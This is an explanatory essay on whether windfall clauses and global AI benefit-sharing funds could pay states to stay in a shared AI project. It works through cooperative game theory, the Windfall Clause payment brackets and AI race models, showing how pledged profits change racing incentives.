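# Windfall Clauses and Global AI Benefit-Sharing Funds as Payments to Prevent Rival AI Projects

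## Paying members to stay in a shared AI project

In AI policy, benefit sharing means efforts to spread the gains from advanced AI more widely among countries, by providing money, access to models, or the resources to build AI. Its supporters mostly argue for it on grounds of fairness and development. The same payments might also discourage rival projects, because a government that draws a reliable income from somebody else's AI project has less reason to start a competing one, especially if doing so would end the income. Whether such a payment could work depends on its size, source and terms. Cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies groups who gain by acting together, provides a precise way to analyze all three.

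### The parties and the rival project

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier models. The states that host these companies, chiefly the United States and China, can regulate them, fund them or cut off their foreign customers. Most other states have no frontier developer, though some supply chips, minerals or electricity to those that do. Groups within a state may also have plans that differ from the government's. For example, Saudi Arabia has a deal with the American chip designer Nvidia, while the Saudi start-up Humain has launched a platform that runs on a Chinese company's open model, according to AsiaOne's *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

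A shared project is an AI development effort whose members accept common rules and divide its gains. Nobody has yet built one at the frontier. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. It would start with a pilot, grow as the pilot succeeds, absorb the remaining projects and only then seek agreements with adversaries. The main incentive to join would be access to advanced chips. A single worldwide project would go further. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), it would let former competitors choose a better balance between development and safety research, but it would also require perhaps unprecedented coordination and could create a body more powerful than any of its members.

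A rival project is a serious attempt to build frontier AI outside those common rules. Defection means leaving or refusing the shared project to start, join or supply a rival, so a country that only sells electricity to a rival has also defected.

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) lists several alternatives that states behind the AI leaders can already consider: national models, pooled efforts to build frontier models and hardware, and control of a chokepoint in the supply chain. It also describes why these alternatives now look more attractive. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its Mythos and Fable models, less than two weeks after the company had announced wider access to Mythos for institutions in fifteen partner countries. The US later lifted the restriction, but governments relying on those models had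 learned that their access depended on Washington. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone, but several together can keep some technological independence.

Two blocs are now competing for these states. The American-led Pax Silica works on AI supply chains, and the China-inspired World AI Cooperation Organization seeks influence over global standards. Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks. AsiaOne reports that the US State Department has since said a country cannot be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision. The competition shows that governments already face a choice between camps, and that many would rather not make it. But neither bloc is a shared project in the sense used here, because neither develops a common frontier system and divides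 the proceeds.

### Why a rival project worries people

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of racing. The first is that a state may lose the race and face a rival with a decisive advantage. The second is war, because a state that sees itself falling behind may attack before the gap becomes permanent. They doubt that the United States or China would lightly strike a nuclear-armed opponent over its data centres, but think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly improving itself at speed. The third is loss of control over the AI itself, as racers take time and money away from safety research. The number of projects directly affects this third danger, since the least cautious developer can determine the outcome for everyone.

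Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the safety worry. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A lab that arrives early has a better chance at a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain. Each lab therefore keeps the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it adds. In the model, when three labs race, the dangerous stretch of development (from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under one common rule on research spending, that stretch lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%.

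Those figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 75% input from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the paper also runs a milder case at 25%. Two of the results are more useful for their direction than their size. Adding labs makes each lab race harder, provided that the industry's total hazard at a given level of research does not depend on the number of labs. And restraint by one lab achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. A payer who wanted safety would therefore have to keep every serious developer under such a rule. The harm in this model comes from competition between labs rather than from their number as such, since Gan finds that if every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace.

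Some evidence comes from people as well as models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players choosing between safe and unsafe development respond to the level of risk, their own taste for risk, or their position in the race. Its main finding was that falling behind drives unsafe development. The experiment was much simpler than a real government decision, but it suggests a difficulty for stabilizing payments, since the states they would have to win over are mostly behind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts. One participant revised their scores after reading the others' comments, reasoning that cutting corners under competitive pressure could cause quite severe harms.

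Building a rival project also means duplicating costs. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing five gigawatts, about as much as a city of a million people, and cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

None of this shows that a particular state is about to launch a rival project. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing toward superintelligence, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. Paying to prevent a rival project is worthwhile only if the rival is a real possibility.

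### The coalition game

A coalition game consists of a set of players and a function v that gives, for every group C of players, the total v(C) that the group can earn by working together. The members of a group may divide their total however they like. A group's outside option is what it could get by leaving, which is v(C). If a division of the joint gains pays a group less than its outside option, the group can leave and make all its members better off. The core is the set of divisions under which no group of any size can do this.

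Some games have an empty core, meaning that every way of dividing the full coalition's earnings gives some group a reason to leave. This can happen even when the players earn more together than they could in any other arrangement. In *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games*, Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues (2009) asked how much outside money it would take to stabilize such a game. An external party offers the full coalition an extra sum Δ, so it has v(all) + Δ to divide, while every smaller group still earns what it earned before. The cost of stability is the smallest Δ, zero or more, that makes the core non-empty.

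Suppose three states, A, B and C, can together earn 100 from a shared AI project. Any two of them can leave and earn 80 between them, but one state alone earns 0. This is a crude version of the position Brookings describes, with each state helpless alone and a smaller alliance worth a good deal.

Staying together is plainly the best arrangement, since 100 beats the 80 that a pair and a leftover state could produce. Now try to divide the 100. An equal split gives each state 33⅓, so any pair holds 66⅔ between them and could leave to share 80. Suppose A and B take 40 each and leave C with 20. Then C can approach A, offer 45 and keep 35 out of the 80 they would earn as a pair, and both gain by it. Other divisions run into the same trouble, as a short sum shows. Write a, b and c for the three payments. To keep every pair in place,

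a + b ≥ 80, a + c ≥ 80, and b + c ≥ 80.

Each state appears in two of these conditions, so adding them gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 240, which means the three payments must total at least 120. The project earns only 100, so no division of its earnings meets all the conditions, and the core is empty. An outsider therefore has to add at least 20.

Twenty is also enough. With 120 to divide, each state can have 40:

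| Group | Can earn by leaving | Receives if 100 is split equally | Receives if 120 is split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 0 | 33⅓ | 40 |
| Two states | 80 | 66⅔ | 80 |

No state or pair can now do better by leaving, so the cost of stability is exactly 20. With that payment, the only stable division is 40 each, because if one state received more, the other two would share less than the 80 they could get by leaving together. This stability is fragile because a pair also gains nothing by staying, so a sensible payer would add a margin.

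The payment needed depends heavily on what members could earn outside the project. If any pair could earn 90 on its own, the three members would need 135 in total to stay, and the payer would have to provide 35 of it. If a pair could earn only 66⅔ or less, no payment would be needed. States therefore have a reason to appear more capable of defecting than they are. In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Justen warns that governments expecting a reward for slowing their AI programmes may speed them up first to strengthen their bargaining position.

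Paying a state outside the project can cost less than outbidding its offers to members. Suppose the payer wants only A and B to stay together and does not mind what C does. If C gets nothing, it will offer A or B almost all of the 80 that the new pair would earn. To resist, A and B need 80 each, or 160 in total, and they earn only 80 as a pair, so the payer must add 80. If the payer also gives C money, 40 for each of the three is enough, and the payer adds only 40. Bachrach and colleagues work through this case in different units.

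The game simplifies two things that matter for AI. It fixes what a pair can earn regardless of what the third state does, but the value of a real rival project would depend on whether the first one continued, and a disaster in either could hurt everyone. It also assumes that members can transfer gains to one another in any amount, which is true of money but much less true of military security. Bachrach and colleagues leave both complications to future research. The 20 in the example therefore illustrates how the parts fit together and is not an estimate.

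### What the outside payer must bring

A payment that falls slightly short of the amount needed is no better than one that falls far short. If the payer has 19 instead of 20, the three states have 119 to divide, so some pair must receive less than 80 between them and still gains by leaving.

The money also has to come from outside the bargain. If A promises the others 20 out of its own share, the total is still 100 and the core is still empty. This is a problem for any scheme funded by a company inside the project, because the company's profits may already be part of the 100.

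Payment must depend on all three states staying in the coalition. Suppose the outsider gives each state 6⅔ whether or not it stays. A pair that leaves now has its original 80 plus 13⅓ in payments, so every pair needs at least 93⅓ to stay. Giving every pair that much takes 140, but the three states together have only 120. The shortfall is still 20, as it was before the outsider spent 20.

Finally, the members have to believe the promise. States that see only an even chance of receiving the 20, and weigh the payment by those odds, will value it at 10 and leave. The payer would have to promise 40 for the promise to be worth 20 to them.

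### Proposals that might supply the payment

Three kinds of proposal could in principle be used to pay members to stay. In a profit pledge, an AI company binds itself to give away part of its profits if they become extremely large; the Windfall Clause is the main example. A dividend scheme gives a public or international fund a stake in the income from AI, and the fund pays the returns to ordinary people, in some versions worldwide. A capacity fund pays for computing power, training, data and access to models so that poorer states can build and use AI themselves.

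These schemes were designed mainly to promote fairness or development. Justen observes that earlier work on international benefit sharing focused mainly on welfare and equality, and argues for also using it as a bargaining tool. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives a fuller account of motives. Some supporters want inclusive growth, some want countries to have technology they control, and others, especially in the leading AI states, have geopolitical aims. These include winning market share from China and calming a race by making it less harmful to lose. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, comes closer to using benefits to stabilize an agreement, suggesting that shared resources could draw in states that are not at the forefront. But a benefit that persuades states to join may not persuade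 them to stay, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists the incentives that might bring other countries into a centralised project as a research question.

A development fund would normally pay the countries with the greatest need, and would be reluctant to cut off a poor population because its government had bought chips from a rival bloc. A payment meant to keep members in a shared AI project goes to whoever could make a rival project work, and it has to stop if they try to do so.

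## The Windfall Clause and its payment formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first proposed a Windfall Clause in *Superintelligence* (2014), according to EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. In his version, an AI company would promise in advance that profits up to a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year, would go to its shareholders as usual, and that everything above the ceiling would go to humanity as a whole. Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing because any particular company was so unlikely to reach the ceiling.

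Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute liked the idea but did little with it for some years because they were unsure whether directors could lawfully promise to give away so much of their shareholders' money. Cullen O'Keefe, an intern there in 2018, looked into the law and concluded that they could, as O'Keefe recalls in the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O'Keefe* (2020). *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) then developed the idea into an outline contract with a payment formula.

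The contract is between the signatory, the company that makes the promise, and the distributor, the organisation that receives the money and spends it or passes it on. Each year the signatory would divide its total pre-tax profits, including those of its subsidiaries, by gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. An agreed body such as the World Bank would supply the GWP figure. The formula then turns the resulting percentage into the sum that the signatory owes the distributor.

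### The brackets

The formula works like a progressive income tax, with a higher rate on each successive band of profit. The last column of the table, worked out from these rates, gives the share of its total profit that a company would owe on reaching the top of each band.

| Annual profits as a share of GWP | Rate on profits within the band | Share of all profits owed at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|
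| Up to 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | 0.9% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | 18.1% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% | 46.8% |

O'Keefe and colleagues treat 1% of GWP as the rough threshold for a windfall. Their main example is a company that earns $5 trillion from AI in 2060, when the OECD's forecast puts GWP at $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The profit is about 1.9% of GWP, so it reaches into the 20% band:

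- The first $268 billion is free of any obligation.
- The next $2,412 billion, up to 1% of GWP, is charged at 1%, which makes $24.12 billion.
- The remaining $2,320 billion is charged at 20%, which makes $464 billion.

The company owes $488.12 billion for the year, a little under 10% of its profit.

No company has come near that level. Saudi Aramco, the most profitable company of 2018, earned about $111 billion, or 0.13% of that year's GWP. Under the brackets, it would have owed 1% of the roughly $25 billion above the threshold, or about $250 million. Apple came second with $59.5 billion and would have owed nothing.

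Because the brackets apply to each company separately, the total payment depends on how concentrated the profits are. Suppose five companies each earn 0.9% of GWP. Each owes 1% of its profits above 0.1% of GWP, so together they pay 0.04% of GWP. One company earning the same total, 4.5% of GWP, would owe about 0.71%, nearly eighteen times as much. O'Keefe accepts in the interview that the AI industry as a whole could earn a windfall without any single company doing so. A shared project that brought several developers into one company would owe far more than the same developers would as competitors.

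### Six design aims

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the formula to meet six aims: transparency, scale-sensitivity, adequacy, pre-windfall commitment, incentive alignment and competitiveness. They think the brackets roughly meet all six, but the brackets meet some aims much better than others.

Scale-sensitivity means the sum owed should depend on the size of the world economy when payment is due. The brackets fully achieve this because they are percentages of GWP. A trillion-dollar profit would have been a windfall in 2018, when GWP was about $86 trillion, but in a $268 trillion economy it would fall in the 1% band.

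The 1% band exists so that a signatory starts paying small sums before it earns a windfall, an aim called pre-windfall commitment. A company that has paid for several years will struggle to persuade a court that it never meant to be bound. Early payments also let the distributor settle its procedures while there is little money to fight over. The rate is close to what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity.

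Incentive alignment requires that a signatory always keep more money when it earns more. Under the brackets, it keeps at least half of every extra dollar, and the total it owes never jumps. Bostrom's original version fails this test because shareholders would gain nothing from profits above the ceiling. The brackets have one awkward point, at 1% of GWP, where the amount a company saves by hiding a dollar of profit rises from one cent to twenty.

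The brackets make the payment only partly transparent. Anyone who understands income tax can calculate the payment from the profit, but the profit itself is harder to determine. As O'Keefe says in the interview, companies can change the profit figure by spending more or moving money around.

The aim of adequacy is for the payment to match the problems it is meant to address. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that $488 billion is more than Americans gave to charity in 2018 and about a tenth of the US federal budget for 2019, but they do not estimate how much would be enough. A payment meant to hold a shared project together would face a stricter test, since it would have to cover the whole cost of stability. The formula depends on the signatory's profits and the size of the world economy, not on what a state could gain by leaving, so the payment might be many times too large one year and slightly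 too small to work the next.

Competitiveness means that signing should not put a company at a serious disadvantage. The brackets protect a company that has already succeeded, because it owes large sums only once it is among the most profitable in history. Even then, the 20% rate is slightly below the American corporate tax rate of 21%. The 50% bracket is very unlikely to matter, because a company with a 20% profit margin would need half of all the revenue in the world to reach it. But companies also compete for investors long before they earn such profits, and an investor who hopes for an enormous return may prefer a company that has not promised to give part of it away.

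### What signing would cost

Companies are more likely to sign if the promise's expected cost is low, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American courts would judge the directors' decision by its expected cost on the day they signed.

Their estimate uses the same $5 trillion company. Suppose that in 2019 it had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060, a date chosen to match a survey of when AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at all tasks. Suppose also that, if it succeeded, it would owe $488.12 billion every year from 2060 onward, forever. Money promised for the distant future is worth less than money today, so they discount the payments at 10% a year, roughly the cost of capital for internet software companies. The first payment is 41 years away. They multiply by 0.9 for each year of waiting:

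488.12 × (0.9⁴¹ + 0.9⁴² + 0.9⁴³ + …) = 64.93 billion dollars

A 1% chance of having to pay that is worth about $649 million.

There is a slip in the method. If money earns 10% a year, a dollar today becomes $1.10 next year, so a dollar next year is worth 1/1.1 of a dollar now. That is 90.9 cents rather than 90. The difference is tiny over one year but builds up over 41. The standard calculation is:

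488.12 × (1/1.1⁴¹ + 1/1.1⁴² + 1/1.1⁴³ + …) = 107.85 billion dollars

The expected cost is then about $1.08 billion, two-thirds higher than the published figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues compare their $649 million cost estimate with the $414 million (in 2010 dollars) given in 2015 by the drug company Gilead Sciences, that year's largest corporate cash donor. They conclude that signing would cost only about 60% more than leading corporate philanthropy, but with the corrected figure it would cost 160% more.

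The argument still holds because the comparison made the clause look too expensive. It set Gilead's donation of $414 million in a single year against $1.08 billion, the cost of the entire commitment. Spread evenly over all future years at the same 10% rate, that cost is about $108 million a year, roughly a quarter of Gilead's donation.

The expected cost depends much more on the date and the odds than on the slip. If the first payment were ten years away instead of 41, and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be about $20.7 billion. If the chance of success were also 10% instead of 1%, it would be about $207 billion. The promise is cheap for a company that thinks enormous profits are remote and unlikely, which was a more natural view for a leading AI developer in 2019 than it is now. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the project as time-sensitive because a company with a clear prospect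 of a windfall has much more to lose by signing.

### Shares, bonds and other triggers

The brackets were an illustration, and O'Keefe says in the interview that it would be very surprising if they turned out to be the right formula. By then, O'Keefe had come to favour using the company's market value as the trigger instead. Managers can shrink reported profits fairly easily, but few want to lower their own share price. The drawback is that a highly valued company might owe money in a year when it made no profit.

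A signatory could also pay in shares. Once its profits or market value passed a set level, it would issue new shares to a non-profit, which would then receive part of all later profits at the expense of existing shareholders. The signatory could arrange this by giving the non-profit contingent convertible bonds, which turn into shares only if a stated event occurs, in this case a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues favour non-voting shares, to avoid the legal problems of handing over control of a company.

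Shares would help a signatory attract investors. If it needed money, it could sell new preferred shares, whose owners would be paid ahead of the non-profit and so would lose nothing to the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues call this their best current answer to the worry that capital would flow to companies that had not signed. They add that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

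Another variant caps what investors can earn and gives away the rest. OpenAI adopted such a structure in 2019, limiting its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. A cap more directly limits the enormous fortunes of a few shareholders, but it eventually leaves some of them with shares that can never pay another dividend.

O'Keefe and colleagues also consider adjusting the terms to each company's prospects when it signs. A company more likely to earn a windfall would promise a smaller share of it, so that signing cost every company about the same. That might attract more signatories, but it would work poorly as a stabilizing payment, because the companies most likely to have the money would have promised the smallest shares.

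### Giving way to a tax

A private contract cannot stop a government from taxing windfall profits, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not want it to. They accept that taxes set by democratic governments are often more legitimate than corporate giving, and that companies may be more likely to pay them. But they argue that the clause needs the agreement of only a few companies and can send money abroad, whereas a national tax would mostly benefit the collecting country's own citizens. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle-ground approach for cases where taxation may fall short.

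A company that had to pay both a heavy windfall tax and the full pledge might face an excessive burden. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) suggested releasing a company from the pledge if the two together passed a reasonable limit. Under the 2020 proposal, a well-designed and broadly legitimate global tax should replace the clause, but not a badly planned national one. Since nobody can write that distinction into a contract decades ahead, the proposal suggests requiring a signatory to petition an independent international body, which would decide whether a particular tax was good enough.

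This provision would matter a great deal to countries that expected to receive the money. If the body were too easily satisfied, the signatory's home government could pass a tax that sent money meant for the whole world into its own budget.

### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues give three commercial reasons for signing: goodwill among customers, better relations with employees, and protection from hostile governments. On employees, they cite a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and some have protested against their employers' contracts, so a good reputation could be valuable. But it is doubtful that this particular promise would improve a company's reputation much. O'Keefe and colleagues call signing a costly signal of good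 intentions, which is hard to reconcile with their own estimate that it costs very little.

The political reason is stronger. A company that earned more than 1% of GWP, perhaps while many people were losing their jobs, would face demands for heavy taxes or even nationalization, so it might fare worse without the clause. There is a precedent in Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and began to fear nationalization. In 1946 it offered the colonial government 100 million Belgian francs for social welfare. The governor turned the money down because accepting it would have drawn attention to how much the company was making.

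Signing is also attractive because the company would gain goodwill immediately and pay only much later, if at all. O'Keefe thinks that in practice much would depend on whether managers and employees simply liked the idea.

By the same reasoning, directors should be less willing to sign the closer they believe their company is to a windfall, because they have a duty to their shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues make this point when they respond to the worry that signing would make a company look boastful. They argue that a signature should rationally be taken as evidence that the company does not expect such profits soon. If so, the companies that sign most readily will tend to be the ones that never have to pay.

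O'Keefe and colleagues also consider the objection that a clause cheap enough for companies to sign cannot be worth much to the public. They reply that some of its benefits do not depend on any payment. People who know they would share in a windfall may worry less about AI, and each signature strengthens the expectation that companies will develop AI for the common good. They also argue that the public should discount the benefit of preventing a lasting concentration of wealth and power much less steeply than shareholders discount future payments. At a 10% discount rate, a dollar paid in 2060 was worth only two cents to a shareholder in 2019, but such a concentration would do about as much harm whether it began in 2040 or 2060.

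This is a good answer if the aim is to prevent lasting inequality. It works less well if the aim is to discourage rival projects, because a government deciding whether to start one will consider how likely it is to be paid. The 1% in the example combines uncertainty about whether AI will produce a windfall for anybody with uncertainty about whether the winner will be a company that has signed the clause. The first need not count against the clause, since without a windfall a rival project would probably earn little either. But a government would have to take the second seriously unless all the leading developers had signed.

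Timing is also a problem, because a government has to decide whether to pursue a rival project years before any company's profits pass 1% of GWP. Until then, companies owe almost nothing under the formula.

### Who would hand out the money

O'Keefe and colleagues leave the choice of distributor open, but they sketch three possibilities in an appendix.

The Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would be a grant-making body run by experts in fields such as public health and economics, who would look for the projects that did the most good per dollar. To prevent corruption, the fund would require several managers to approve each grant and bar them from approving grants that mainly benefited their own countries. It could also limit how much any one country received. An outside party would have a contractual right to sue managers who strayed from the fund's purpose. To keep wealthier countries' support,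 the clause could guarantee every country a fixed amount, perhaps in proportion to its population.

The Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. The $488 billion in the example would come to about $61 a year for each of eight billion people. O'Keefe suggests in the interview that one trust for every 100,000 people might be easier to manage, which would mean about 80,000 trusts. Spreading them across countries would also make it harder for any one government to seize the money, and the clause could end payments to any trust that became corrupt. The Windfall Trust might buy the company or its assets, returning some of the money to the company's investors.

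The AI for Good Fund would use AI to pursue internationally agreed aims, such as the United Nations' development goals. A board drawn from governments, AI companies, development experts and elected representatives would finance specialist teams in areas such as health or infrastructure. The teams could buy computing power, pay for access to existing AI systems and train local staff. O'Keefe and colleagues mention in a footnote that one team might work on international stability.

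They see stability as one of the benefits of sharing in general. The 2019 paper suggests that cross-border payments could make countries compete less bitterly for the gains from AI, and O'Keefe says in the interview that a credible advance arrangement should leave countries "less likely to take destabilizing actions". The 2020 proposal adds that a government that nationalized a signatory would anger every other country expecting a share of the company's profits. The payments would therefore give foreign governments a reason to defend the company.

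But O'Keefe and colleagues place no conditions on recipients' behavior. A country could start a rival AI project and still qualify for grants from the Wellbeing Fund, and its citizens would keep their equal shares in the Windfall Trust. Limiting what any one country can receive is a sensible protection against corruption, but it would also stop the fund from paying more to dissuade the few states that could build a serious rival.

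## Whether pledged profits make an AI race safer

O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause mainly to spread wealth, but a pledge also changes what a company gains by winning an AI race. If the winner has promised to give away much of its profits, coming second is less bad, and rivals have less reason to cut corners to avoid it. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added a pledge to an older model of an AI race to work out when this effect would appear.

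### The race without a pledge

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, which reflects its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety is also the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

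The value of losing depends on enmity, which measures how bad a rival's success is compared with a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A losing team's payoff is 1 minus its enmity if the winner's AI works, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.25 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. The leader would like to take full precautions, but the follower could then win by choosing a safety level just under 0.75. More generally, if the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win with slightly less than s − 0.25, and that is also roughly its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, it expects 0.5s. Winning is the better choice for the follower whenever s is above 0.5, so 0.5 is the most caution the leader can afford. The general rule, up to a maximum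 of 1, is

winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity.

The race in this example has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. The leader expects a payoff of 0.5 and the follower 0.25. The follower never overtakes the leader, but the threat of being overtaken is enough to make the leader careless.

Lower enmity makes the race safer, and so does a technology that rewards skill more than risk-taking. Extra teams usually make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a definite reason to cut its precautions. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

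Some real developers appear to feel this pressure. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic recently narrowed its conditions for delaying a model that could pose catastrophic risk.

### Adding a pledge

Bova and colleagues introduce two quantities. The pledged share, τ (the Greek letter tau), is the part of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written here as w, measures how bad it is for the money to go to the chosen causes, again compared with a disaster. At a donation enmity of 0.2, a company values a donated dollar at 80 cents. With e for ordinary enmity, the payoffs become

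winner: (1 − τw) × safety

loser: [(1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w)] × safety.

Both companies get the same benefit from the donated part of the prize, so they disagree only about the part the winner keeps. They behave exactly as they would in a race without a pledge but with a lower enmity:

effective enmity = e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τw).

If donation enmity is 0.2 in the two-company example, a pledge of five-ninths of the prize (about 56%) halves effective enmity from 0.5 to 0.25. That equals the leader's advantage, so the winner's safety rises to 1. The table compares this pledge with others.

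| Pledged share | Winner's safety | Winner's payoff | Loser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| 56% | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With the 56% pledge, the winner keeps 0.44 of the prize and gives away 0.56, which it values at 0.44. The prize is therefore worth 0.89 to the winner, only 0.11 less than without the pledge. In return, the prize becomes certain, where before it had an even chance of being lost in a disaster. The loser gains because it no longer faces disaster and because it values the donations more than the winner's private profits. It also has no reason to undermine the arrangement. To overtake a fully cautious leader, it would have to cut its own safety to 0.75, and winning would then be worth 0.75 × 0.89, or 0.67, the same as it already gets by losing.

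A pledge has to be large to make the race much safer. The company in O'Keefe and colleagues' main example would owe a little under 10% of its profit, and a pledge of that size barely changes the race. Once the race is fully safe, however, a larger pledge costs the leader money without making the race any safer, so a leader would choose to pledge 56% rather than 100%, while the loser would prefer 100%.

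The pledge works because the loser values the donations. If both companies thought the donations were wasted, donation enmity would be 1 and effective enmity would stay at 0.5 however much they pledged, because the waste would reduce the payoffs from winning and losing by the same proportion. If they regarded the donations as no better than a rival's success (a donation enmity of 0.5), a pledge of 67% would still make the race safe and leave both better off. At a donation enmity of 0.8, full safety would require a pledge of 83%, and the leader would refuse to sign because the winner's payoff would drop to 0.33.

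### Signing early or late

The worked case is a late pledge, which the companies sign once they know their positions. Bova and colleagues also study an early pledge, which companies sign before they know even their own capability. Their base case has two companies, an enmity of 0.5, and capabilities that can fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, their formulas give a 23% chance of disaster and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company.

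Because the race could be extremely close, only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees full safety in advance. Each company then gets 1 − w whether it wins or loses, and it gains by signing if donation enmity is below about 0.42. Bova and colleagues call this cutoff the donation enmity limit and put it at 0.4.

The limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, because companies have more to gain from making it safe. With five companies instead of two, the chance of disaster is 45% and the limit is 0.67. Companies would then sign away the entire prize even if they would rather a competitor kept it than have it go to the chosen causes. Part of this increase comes from the number of companies, because a full pledge also insures them against losing, and a company with four rivals is more likely to lose than a company with one. Even in a perfectly safe race, the limit would rise from 0.25 with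 two companies to 0.4 with five. Bova and colleagues advise policymakers against making a race more dangerous to encourage signing, because the negotiations might fail and the added danger would remain.

For a late pledge, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 + the winner's original safety). This is 0.67 in the worked case and never below 0.5 in a race that is not already safe. Bova and colleagues conclude that companies often have a stronger reason to sign late than early, and that companies that sign early will rarely want to leave once they learn their position in the race.

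That conclusion is too optimistic about clear leaders. If a leader's advantage is at least as large as the enmity, it can take full precautions without any clause, so the pledge costs it money and gains it nothing. In the base case, this happens in 56% of races. If both companies had pledged everything and donation enmity were 0.2, the leader would prefer no clause in 64% of races. If it left, little safety would be lost, because these races are safe or nearly safe anyway, but the payments would stop. The pledge would therefore be least reliable for a government counting on a share of the windfall when one company was far ahead, which is also when that company's profits would probably be largest.

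### What has to be true

Bova and colleagues propose that the clause bind no company until every competitor has signed. Economists call this an assurance contract. It prevents a company from waiting for others to make the race safer at their own expense, but it also lets any one company block the clause by refusing to sign.

Requiring unanimity may rule out some useful partial agreements. In the worked case, if only the leader made the 56% pledge, losing would become more attractive to the follower, and the winner's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The leader would gain even by signing alone, since its payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.67. If only the follower signed, safety would rise to just 0.57.

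A lab that slows down unilaterally reduces risk less than one that unilaterally pledges its profits. In Gan's model, if one of three labs slows its research to the pace a common rule would set, the risk of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three to that rule.

Bova and colleagues also assume that a disaster hurts every racer equally. A state that expected to escape most of the damage would gain less from a safer race, so it would have less reason to pledge profits for it.

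The prize must also be something the winner can divide. Bova and colleagues note that it could include market share or economic power as well as profit, but a company can donate money much more easily than power. If half the value of winning came from military or political advantages that the winner could not hand over, pledging all the money would amount to pledging half the prize, and safety in the worked case would reach 0.9. For a company, that may be close enough. For governments, the part that cannot be shared is likely to be larger, and it is also the part they most fear a rival gaining.

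All these results assume that the winner pays what it promised. The race model leaves out the legal question of whether a contract could make it do so.

### Who controls the donated money

In the model, the winner and loser care equally about where the donations go. Larks (2023) doubts this in the EA Forum post *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*. If a clause only required a company to spend its windfall for the benefit of humanity, its chief executive would in practice choose the causes. Hardly anyone could prove in court that a cause failed to benefit humanity, and many technology companies have boards that seldom resist a founder.

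One commenter illustrated the argument with numbers, and Larks accepted the summary. A founder who owns 10% of a company can normally spend 10% of its profits freely. If the company pledges half its profits, the founder's own share drops to 5%, but the founder decides where the pledged 50% goes. An executive with strong political interests might well prefer that, and would then have more reason to race.

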